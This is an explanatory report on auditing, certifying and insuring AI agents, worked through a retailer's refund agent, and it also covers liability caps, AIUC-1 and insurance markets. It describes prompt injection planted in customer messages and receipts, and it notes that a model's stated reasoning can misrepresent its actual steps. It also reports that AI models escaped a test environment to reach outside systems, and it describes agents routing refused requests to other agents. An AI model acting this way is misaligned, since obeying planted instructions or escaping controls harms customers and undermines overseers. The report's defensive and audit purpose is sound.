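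Proportionate liability seems fairer to the auditor, which pays only for its own share of the blame. American securities law generally applies this rule to defendants who didn't knowingly break the law. But auditors get sued mainly when the client can't pay, and the lender then bears the client's share. Courts would also struggle to divide the blame for an AI failure between an auditor, a retailer and a model developer.

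A safe harbour protects people who meet conditions set in advance. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. They also want to avoid creating a liability gap, which is harder. An early version of California's SB 813 would instead have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some claims over injury or property damage. That could make it harder for victims to recover money from the company that built the system.

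Some safe harbours protect auditors without limiting the rights of people who relied on a careless report. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith or suspend their accounts. This would protect auditors only from the companies they examine.

The objection that a safe harbour leaves victims unpaid is strongest when its conditions are weak. An auditor who follows demanding standards will seldom be negligent, so the protection would seldom deprive victims of compensation. But if the official method required only 25 test cases, the safe harbour would protect an auditor who ran 25 knowing that this was too few. Standards for AI audits are still so unsettled that legislators would struggle to write good conditions.

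For audits like the retailer's, the best compromise for now is probably a liability cap that is printed in the report and does not apply to fraud or recklessness. The insurer could see the most it could recover from the auditor and pay for a higher limit if it wanted one. A cap is much harder to defend for systems that can injure people, because a patient who never saw the report had no chance to negotiate.

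## What insurance adds

An audit can help an insurer decide whether to cover the refund agent and what to charge. Some people also hope that insurers will make AI systems safer by demanding good audits, since insurers lose money when the systems they cover fail.

### Three kinds of cover

| Cover | Who pays the premium | Event that triggers payment | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cover for harm by an AI system | The retailer or the model's developer | Someone claims that the agent harmed them | The person harmed, and the lawyers who defend the claim |
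| Performance warranty | The retailer, or the company that sold it the agent | The agent's measured performance falls below an agreed level | The retailer, directly or through the seller |
| Professional indemnity | The auditor | A client or other reader claims that the audit was careless | The person who relied on the audit, and the auditor's lawyers |

If the agent emails a customer's order history to a stranger and the customer sues, liability cover may pay. But if the agent sends $190 to someone who wasn't owed it, the retailer loses its own money and faces no claim for liability cover to pay. A performance warranty could cover that loss. The retailer and the insurer might agree on a limit of 1 breach in 1,000 decisions and a fixed payment for each breach above it. Nobody would have to sue or prove carelessness, but both sides would need to agree on how to count breaches, so the auditor's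 criteria could become part of the insurance contract. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the reinsurer Munich Re has sold this kind of cover, called aiSure, since 2018.

Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force. An auditor who lets the policy lapse in May has no cover for a lawsuit in June, even if the audit was in April.

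This cover matters most for small audit firms, but it may protect them less than it appears to. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) lists professional indemnity among the policies that often neither include nor exclude AI risks. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Such wording could exclude nearly every claim against an auditor who examines AI systems, often with an AI grader. Little is public about the price or limits of cover for AI auditors, so anyone who relies on an audit should ask to see the auditor's policy.

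### How an audit can enter the price

Suppose each of the refund agent's breaches costs $80, and one policy covers both wrongful payments and claims over wrongful refusals. At 1,000 breaches a month, the expected loss is $80,000 a month. If the breaches are independent, the total will be within about $5,000 of that in 19 months out of 20. Insuring such a predictable loss makes little sense, because the retailer would pay the insurer $80,000 plus expenses to get $80,000 back. The policy might therefore have a deductible, under which the retailer bears the first $100,000 of losses each month.

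A faulty update is a better reason to buy insurance. Suppose an update raises the breach rate to 5% for three days. The agent makes 100,000 decisions in that time, so it commits about 5,000 breaches instead of 100, which adds about $400,000 in losses. The month's total comes to about $470,000, of which the insurer pays $370,000.

The price of insurance depends on how often a retailer has a bad update. Suppose half of all retailers test their updates carefully and each have one bad update in ten years, while the other half each have nine. The insurer should expect to pay $37,000 a year for a careful retailer and $333,000 for a careless one. If 60 cents of each dollar of premium goes on claims, the premiums should be about $62,000 and $555,000. An insurer that can't tell the two apart has to charge everyone about $308,000. Many careful retailers would refuse to pay that much, and as they left,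 the premium would have to rise towards $555,000, a process economists call adverse selection.

An audit lets careful retailers prove that they are careful. How much they save depends on how accurate it is:

| Share of careless retailers that pass the audit | Premium for a retailer that passes |
|---|---|
| None | $62,000 |
| 10% | $107,000 |
| 50% | $226,000 |
| All | $308,000 |

For this policy, the auditor's review of how the retailer tests updates matters more than a precise estimate of the breach rate. But the insurer still needs to know that the ordinary rate is low. If it were 0.3%, the retailer's losses would exceed the deductible every month, and the insurer would pay nearly $1.7 million a year.

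Insurance can also make the retailer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose careful testing costs $50,000 a year. Without insurance, it prevents more than $300,000 a year in expected losses. With insurance, a bad update costs the retailer only an extra $20,000, because its share of the month's losses rises from $80,000 to the $100,000 deductible. Testing then saves the retailer $16,000 a year, which is less than testing costs, so the retailer has a financial reason to stop. The insurer could make testing a condition of cover and have an auditor check during the year that testing continues.

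### Many customers of one model

The same update could also hit many retailers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 10% chance of a $400,000 loss in a given year. The expected total is $40 million. If the failures are independent, the total will be below about $49 million in 99 years out of 100. If instead all the retailers rent the same model and every loss comes from a faulty update to it, the expected total is still $40 million, but each year the insurer has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $400 million.

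To survive that year, the insurer needs access to $360 million more than the expected loss, compared with $9 million in the independent case. If this capital costs 10% a year, it adds $36,000 to the cost of each policy instead of $900. Adding customers makes the total loss more predictable when their failures are independent, but makes the bad year worse when the customers share a model. If the retailers were split evenly among four models that failed independently, the insurer would need about $200 million in total to cover all but the worst 1% of years. The insurer would therefore want to know which model each retailer uses, as well as how good each retailer's audit is.

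Real failures probably fall between these extremes, because retailers use different instructions and payment limits. Still, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers would also struggle to recover the money from the provider. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

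### The market in late 2026

Many older policies don't mention AI, and insurers call the resulting exposure "silent AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells AI-specific policies, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider these warnings overblown and part of an effort to sell new products.

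Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Neither would make much difference to the retailer's refund losses, because general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses. Exclusions in professional liability and cyber policies would matter more.

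CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. These figures overstate the change so far, because an insurer can get an exclusion approved and never apply it. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. But other exclusions are already in use. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. The Insurance Services Office is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

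At the same time, specialist insurers are adding explicit cover:

| Provider | Cover | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays when a system misses an agreed performance target | None reported |
| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover within existing types of policy | None reported |

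CFC added AI cover to seven product lines in June and to its intellectual property policy in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Buyers still have to check whom a policy covers. An AI extension from AXA XL, for example, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use someone else's service, so it probably wouldn't help the retailer.

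The largest developers need far more cover than these policies offer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle copyright claims.

Insurers have published very little about the AI claims they have paid. The amounts people usually quote are losses, such as the C$812 that Air Canada owed a passenger or the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its executives. These examples show that losses vary enormously, but not how often losses happen or how much of the money insurers paid.

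### Whether insurers will discipline the market

In the hopeful view, insurers will demand good audits because they bear the losses from AI failures and so want accurate evidence about the systems they cover. Developers and deployers would then have to become safer to get affordable cover, and careless auditors would lose work. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare this to how fire insurance rewarded safer buildings. All three work for or advise AIUC, and two of them founded it.

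Insurers have promoted safety in other fields. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its safety codes still shape building law. Car insurers funded crash tests that influenced how manufacturers design cars. An insurer might also improve AI audits by choosing and paying the auditor itself. The retailer benefits from a lenient report, but an insurer that relies on one pays more claims than it planned for. This would deal with the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove.

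Insurers bear only the losses they cover. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to pay for evidence about it. The retailer then bears its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful, but customers may go unpaid if it goes bankrupt. Liability insurers also pay only when someone is liable. If refused customers never sue, their losses cost the insurer nothing, and it has no reason to ask the auditor to look for wrongful refusals. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) warns that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it.

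Catastrophic harm is an even harder case because it can exceed any policy's limit. An insurer whose limit is $300 million pays the same whether the damage is $300 million or $300 billion, so it gains nothing by reducing damage above that limit, though it does gain by making either disaster less likely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the industry could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if it coordinates, and suggests that catastrophic risks may need government support or an insurer that developers own jointly.

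Insurers want accurate evidence but have little of it. In a 2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association found that participants' answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Checks designed for cyber insurance may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's finding that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters, so she has an interest in the result, but prompt injection and mistaken refunds are plainly different problems from stolen passwords.

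Insurers sometimes work to prevent losses even when data is scarce. Trout finds that they tend to do more of this when a single loss could be huge, because they can't afford to wait and learn from claims. But liability insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid blame. If an audit finds that a retailer ignored a known flaw in its AI system, a customer's lawyer could use the report in court. The insurer might therefore prefer that nobody write the finding down, even though fixing the flaw would help customers more.

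The weakest step is the claim that **insurers will demand good audits**. Suppose one insurer requires a $60,000 audit and a rival asks only for a questionnaire. Careful retailers may accept the audit if the discount is large enough, as it would be in the earlier example. But no discount could justify the audit for a small shop that pays $5,000 for cover. The rival may also underprice the risk to win customers, and years may pass before large claims expose the mistake.

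Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical that insurance will make AI safer. As CSIS summarises their research, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for shallow and inconsistent security measures, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making safeguards such as multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be right, because an insurer can easily ask whether a company uses a particular safeguard, but it is much harder to judge how well the company manages security as a whole, which is closer to what an AI audit involves.

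Nuclear power offers a more encouraging case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up an inspection body and an insurer that they owned together. A plant must belong to the inspection body to buy cover from the insurer, and the inspections affect its premium. Trout considers the system unusually effective. But the operators already had conventional liability insurance when the accident happened. Fear of another accident and a regulator that could revoke licences might have contributed as much to the later improvement as the new insurer did.

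Trout concludes that insurers are most likely to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents, and that a specialised insurer owned by the AI developers would do this best. He doesn't expect one to form unless governments require developers to buy suitable cover. The evidence therefore gives some support to a carefully designed insurance requirement, but much less to the idea that the current market will produce good audits by itself.

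### Setting the standard and arranging the cover

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, certifies agents against it, and arranges insurance for them. Separate audit firms do some of the work; Sensiba, for example, announced that it had provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor. KPMG has had one of its own agents certified, and it reports that AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the certification could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". A firm in that position could be AIUC's customer and also hope to win audit work from it.

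AIUC could earn more by making the standard easier to pass, because more companies would get certificates and buy cover. An auditor who failed too many companies might also lose favour with AIUC, which controls the scheme. There is no public evidence that AIUC has weakened its standard to earn more.

Defenders reply that an organisation that bears losses has a reason to be accurate, because each undeserved certificate will cost it money. This is an advantage over a certifier that earns a fee and has no further involvement with the agent. An organisation that handles claims also learns which failures the standard missed. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss the organisation bears, and companies that arrange insurance often pass most or all of it to other insurers. At its launch in 2025, AIUC told Fortune (2025) that it was working with insurance partners but couldn't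 name them. It hasn't made clear how much of each loss it keeps.

Suppose an organisation earns $40,000 from each retailer it certifies and insures. If it wrongly certifies a careless retailer, the expected claims are $333,000 a year. The organisation still profits from the undeserved certificate if it bears 5% of those claims (about $17,000), but loses money if it bears 20% (about $67,000). Even then, it has no financial reason to care about harms that the policy excludes, although a buyer may assume that the certificate covers them too.

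AIUC could answer much of this criticism by publishing the share of losses it bears and, once there are enough claims, comparing the loss rates of certified and uncertified agents. It could also let a separate body accredit and inspect its auditors. Close links between inspectors and insurers have worked in the nuclear industry, but a public regulator oversees both groups there.

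## How audit carries over to AI agents

Someone who reads a chatbot's wrong answer can still ignore it, but when the refund agent pays $190 to the wrong person, the money is gone before anyone at the retailer knows. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an agent typically goes through hundreds of decision cycles before a person sees the output, if anyone does.

Much of the audit method carries over unchanged. The auditor still needs clear criteria, a random sample of finished work and a reliable grader. But the possible harm depends heavily on the agent's tools and permissions. An agent that can only read orders can't pay anyone, however badly it reasons. If it also has a payment tool, it can lose money, and if it can export customer records, it can leak them.

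Outsiders also write part of what the agent reads. A customer's complaint, a photograph of a receipt or a courier's tracking page can contain a hidden instruction, and an agent that obeys it uses its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. A random sample of past requests is poor evidence about this risk, because attackers choose their inputs and can try again. Because the agent is non-deterministic, a message that failed once may work later. If a planted instruction works 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

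### Errors over many steps

An agent that takes 20 steps to settle a request and gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 20 right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if the steps are independent. Nearly one request in five would contain an error. Reducing that to 1 request in 1,000 would require an error rate of about 1 step in 20,000.

An agent's steps are seldom independent. The agent may notice that it has opened the wrong order and go back. If it repaired half its errors, about 90% of requests would end with no uncorrected error. Errors may also cluster in difficult requests. If the agent handled 19 requests in 20 perfectly and got 80% of steps right on the twentieth, its average would still be 99% per step, but about 95% of requests would be free of errors. The auditor should therefore grade whole requests rather than multiply success rates for single steps.

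The steps still matter, because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. It might pay the correct refund after opening three other customers' records, and a grader who saw only the payment would pass it.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that METR's tests of software agents fitted fairly well with a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent that completed half of all eight-hour tasks would reach 99.9% success only on tasks of about 40 seconds. That is a long extrapolation from 2025 models, and METR's own curves have a somewhat different shape. But it shows why an impressive result on long tasks is little evidence that an agent meets a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 on short ones.

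### Succeeding every time

A buyer may want to know whether an agent will succeed at the same task every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 90%, but pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) ÷ 2, or 58%. If it always fails on one task in ten and never fails on the rest, pass^8 is 90%.

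To estimate pass^k from n trials of a task with c successes, testers use

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

and average the result over all tasks. For a task with 9 successes in 10 trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 9 ÷ 45, or 20%. That looks harsh next to the 43% from raising 0.9 to the eighth power, but it is right on average. If every task had a true success rate of 90% and ten trials, the shortcut would give an average of about 55%.

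The retailer's claim is about the share of all decisions that breach policy, so pass^k can't replace the breach rate, but it does show how failures are spread across tasks. A pass^8 close to the average success rate means the agent fails on particular tasks nearly every time. Engineers can usually find these failures more easily than scattered ones, but so can fraudsters, who can then repeat them.

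Yao et al. (2024) introduced the measure in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that include shop returns. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Newer models complete far more of these tasks, but consistency seems to have improved more slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. That paper appeared in February, so it doesn't cover the strongest current models, but Suzuki's tests of document assessment suggest that inconsistency hasn't disappeared since.

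An insurer can't learn from any of these studies how consistent the retailer's agent is. The auditor can measure this by running a few hundred real requests ten times each in a test copy.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The retailer could write "never refund more than $200 without approval" in the agent's instructions, but it would still need the limit in its payment software. The model processes the instruction along with the rest of its input, and may misinterpret it or follow an instruction planted by a customer instead. The payment limit doesn't depend on the model, provided the agent can't bypass it.

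An auditor can test the payment limit much like an ordinary software control. Every refund passes through the same code, so a few well-chosen tests can reveal more than thousands of random ones. The auditor might try refunds of exactly $200 and $200.01, a refund in another currency, two partial refunds on one order that add up to $300, and many requests at the same moment. The auditor would also check who can change the limit and whether the agent can move money another way, such as by issuing gift cards. To test the written instruction, the auditor would have to run the agent thousands of times, and even if none of the runs failed, the result would be only an upper bound on the failure rate for the kinds of request tried.

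*Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, works through a similar case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The evidence includes transaction limits, the settings that authorise each tool, and records of the agent's tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The deploying company, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

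A $200 ceiling still allows wrongful refusals, payments to the wrong person and repeated claims of $190. The retailer could add a limit per customer to stop one person from claiming repeatedly, but a group of people could still make one claim each.

A cap on total daily refunds would limit the damage from a crowd, but it has to be high enough to avoid blocking honest customers on busy days. If ordinary refunds come to about $1 million on a busy day, the retailer might set the cap at $1.2 million. That leaves room for $200,000 in wrongful refunds on a busy day and $500,000 on a quiet day with $700,000 in ordinary refunds. The total loss also depends on how many days pass before someone notices. AIUC therefore recommends tracking how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse an agent's mistakes, along with the value and speed of the transactions the agent can make.

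### The evidence an auditor needs

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. AIUC advises against relying on this reasoning as a record of why an agent did something, because it may not reflect the steps the model actually took. It recommends execution records instead, which should include what the agent read, each tool it called with the exact inputs and results, the permissions it used, any human approvals, and the consequences.

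The auditor has to check that these logs are complete. The payment processor has its own list of refunds, which the auditor can compare with the agent's log. The log is incomplete if it omits a refund that the processor made, and wrong if it includes one that the processor never made. Refusals produce no refund, so the auditor can check those against the incoming messages that the email and chat systems recorded. The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these records.

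For **identity and permissions**, the auditor needs to know which account the agent uses and everything that account can do. If the agent shares a login with a member of staff, nobody can tell from the payment records which of them paid a refund. The account may also still have permissions it no longer needs, such as access to an export tool from an early trial. Besides reading the list of permissions, the auditor should log in as the agent and try some forbidden actions, because software doesn't always enforce the list.

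Tests need a realistic environment. If the payment tool in the test copy always replies at once but the real one sometimes takes a minute, an agent that pays again when it gets no immediate reply would pass every test and then pay some customers twice. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that differences between simulated and live environments can cause most of the error in a forecast.

But a realistic test environment can be dangerous, because the agent may affect real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to CFO Dive. The retailer's test copy should use fake money and invented customers, and have no connection to the live payment system.

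Approval records show who approved a refund and when, but the auditor also needs to know what that person saw. If the agent misreads an order and writes the summary on the approval screen, a supervisor may approve a $450 refund based on its mistake. The screen should show the order record itself. The auditor can also test supervisors by planting wrongful requests. If they approve 20 out of 50, human approval is a weak control, even if the software always requires it for large refunds.

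Finally, the auditor needs **proof that someone can stop the agent**. At 1,000,000 decisions a month, the agent makes about 23 a minute, so a stop that takes 20 minutes allows about 460 more decisions. A manager's word that there is an off switch doesn't show how long stopping takes. The auditor should watch a drill, preferably one that the staff on duty don't expect, and time it until the last payment goes out. The drill should cover payments already in the queue, the backup model and any other agents that the refund agent started.

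### Several agents and several suppliers

Limiting each agent may not keep the whole system within a safe limit. Ten copies of the agent, each capped at $5,000 a day, can together pay out $50,000 a day. One agent might also pass a refused request to another that can issue unlimited store credit. The safest place for a limit is the payment system, which receives requests from all the agents. The auditor should also trace how permissions pass between agents, since an agent that starts a helper may give the helper access it doesn't need.

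When several agents handle a customer request, their logs need a shared reference number for that request. Without one, the auditor might see that the email agent wrote a summary and that the refund agent paid $180, but not that the summary led to the payment. The auditor should also sample whole requests. If the auditor grades each agent's work separately, every agent may appear to have followed its instructions even when the customer got the wrong refund.

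The retailer may rent the model from one company, the search tool from another and the payment service from a third. Each supplier may have its own audit report, but AIUC warns that suppliers' certificates don't show whether a customer has set up and controlled the system properly. The conclusions in a supplier's SOC 2 report often depend on the customer taking precautions, such as restricting who holds the access keys, so the retailer's auditor has to check that the retailer takes them. If a supplier won't provide evidence, the auditor can test that supplier's part of the system from outside or name it as excluded from the conclusion.

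Having every customer's auditor examine the same model developer would be wasteful. AIUC suggests pooling assurance for the shared parts, while each customer still assesses its own set-up. This would save money, but a mistake in the pooled work would affect every audit that relied on it. AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence".

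### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. AIUC launched it in 2025 and, as Sensiba notes, updates it every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data by task and role |
| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its authorised privileges |
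| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the system's actions |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the system for cyber attacks |

The standard covers much of the evidence that matters for the refund agent. Under the requirement on tool calls, a company should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the inputs to each call, enforce transaction caps and record every call. Outside experts must test the tool calls at least every three months. Other tests cover harmful outputs, invented facts and attempts to manipulate the agent.

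However, some useful controls are optional. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a certified agent may not have it. The requirement that people can intervene while the agent is running is also optional, even though AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that staff should be able to pause an agent and test that they can. None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. A buyer therefore needs to see which controls the assessment covered and what the tests found.

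The company seeking the certificate chooses an AIUC-accredited auditor to examine its controls. According to Sensiba, this includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor, describes the same division of work. Sensiba announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation (Sensiba, 2026). The other audit firms it lists are Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind.

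According to Schellman, AIUC's team helps the client find and fix gaps in its controls, then tests the agent. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor itself and gives no advice. A risk of self-review remains, however, because AIUC issues the certificate after helping the client prepare for it. AIUC also has an interest in the insurance it arranges for certified agents.

Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the client decides which agent to submit, along with its tools and data flows. In some areas of safety and society, documents alone can meet a requirement. Zeltser still considers a certificate useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

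### Who has used it

KPMG announced in August 2026 that it had obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. She said that the certificate doesn't eliminate risk and the firm would need to keep monitoring and testing the agent.

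This is a good sign for an agent that conducts interviews, but 900 tests wouldn't be enough for the retailer's claim. Even if the tests had been independent and used typical requests, and the agent had made no mistakes, they would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.33%, which is more than three times the retailer's limit. The requests also weren't typical, because the testers designed them to challenge the agent.

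Other certified companies include the coding firms Cursor and Lovable, and Fin, which makes a customer-service agent. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that such agents may use customer data, follow business policies and call tools, so Fin is the closest of these companies to the retailer's case. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November the accounting-software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to obtain a certificate.

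The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, added AIUC-1 to its public registry in June (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The listing makes certificates easier to find, but it is weak evidence of the standard's quality because the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1.

### What level of assurance the certificate conveys

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and AIUC launched a joint certification in October 2026. It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reported at the time that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

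The accountant's opinion in a SOC 2 report provides reasonable assurance, while an AIUC-1 certificate states that an agent met the standard's requirements. AIUC calls AIUC-1 an assurance standard, but it told the Financial Stability Board that people shouldn't treat certification as the same as assurance, and that neither term should imply a guarantee of safety.

By itself, the certificate conveys neither limited nor reasonable assurance in the accountants' sense, and combining it with SOC 2 doesn't automatically change that. The accountant's opinion covers the controls and criteria named in it. It covers the agent's behaviour only if the accountant has gathered enough evidence about that behaviour and reached a conclusion on it. A buyer should look for that conclusion in the report rather than infer it from the AICPA's name.

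If the retailer had the certificate, its auditor could still use the test results to decide where to look and might be able to rely on some of the work on controls. But the auditor would also need a random sample of refund decisions to reach a conclusion about the breach rate.

### A model conclusion for the refund agent

AIUC proposes that a conclusion about a deployed agent should identify the system and the limits within which it may operate, the evidence, the findings and limitations, the remaining risks, the person accountable for deployment, and the changes that would require a new assessment. These fit well with what ISAE 3000 already requires of a report. For the refund agent, the central part of the auditor's report might read as follows:

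> We examined, under ISAE 3000, the retailer's statements that at most 1 in 1,000 of its refund agent's decisions breached the refund policy and that its payment software blocked every refund above $200 that no human had approved. Both statements cover 1 to 31 March 2027, when the agent made 1,000,000 decisions. Our conclusion applies to the provider's model version of 12 January 2027, the retailer's instructions of 20 February 2027, and the tools, filters and permissions listed in the appendix. The logs and the provider's records show no change to this configuration during the period. Our criteria were the refund policy of 1 February 2027, the limits in the two statements and the counting rules in the appendix, which count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments. We checked the logs against payment and message records, then drew 20,000 decisions at random. Two people graded each decision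 and a third settled disagreements. They found 7 breaches. With 95% confidence, the breach rate for the period was below 0.07%. We also compared all 1,214 refunds above $200 with the approval records, reviewed every change to the payment limit and tried to exceed it. We found no unapproved refund above $200. In our opinion, which provides reasonable assurance, both statements are fairly stated in all material respects. We also made 600 attempts to manipulate a test copy of the agent. Four obtained refunds that the policy forbids, all below $200. We give no opinion on how well the agent resists attack. We did not examine its handling of customer data, the retailer's other agents, whether the refund policy complies with consumer law, or any decision after 31 March 2027. This conclusion may be a poor guide to later decisions if the configuration or the kinds of request the agent receives change.

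The insurer can use these results to estimate its maximum loss for March. A breach rate of 0.07% would mean about 700 breaches. Excluding refunds that a human approved, each wrongful payment was at most $200, so the total would be at most about $140,000. The breach rate could still be slightly higher than 0.07%, because that bound comes from a sample and has 95% confidence, but the $200 limit comes from a check of every large refund.

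The auditor gives no opinion on attacks because nobody can list all possible attacks and draw a random sample from them. The retailer should still fix the four weaknesses quickly. But if it fixes them by rewriting the agent's instructions, the auditor will have to check whether the breach rate has changed.
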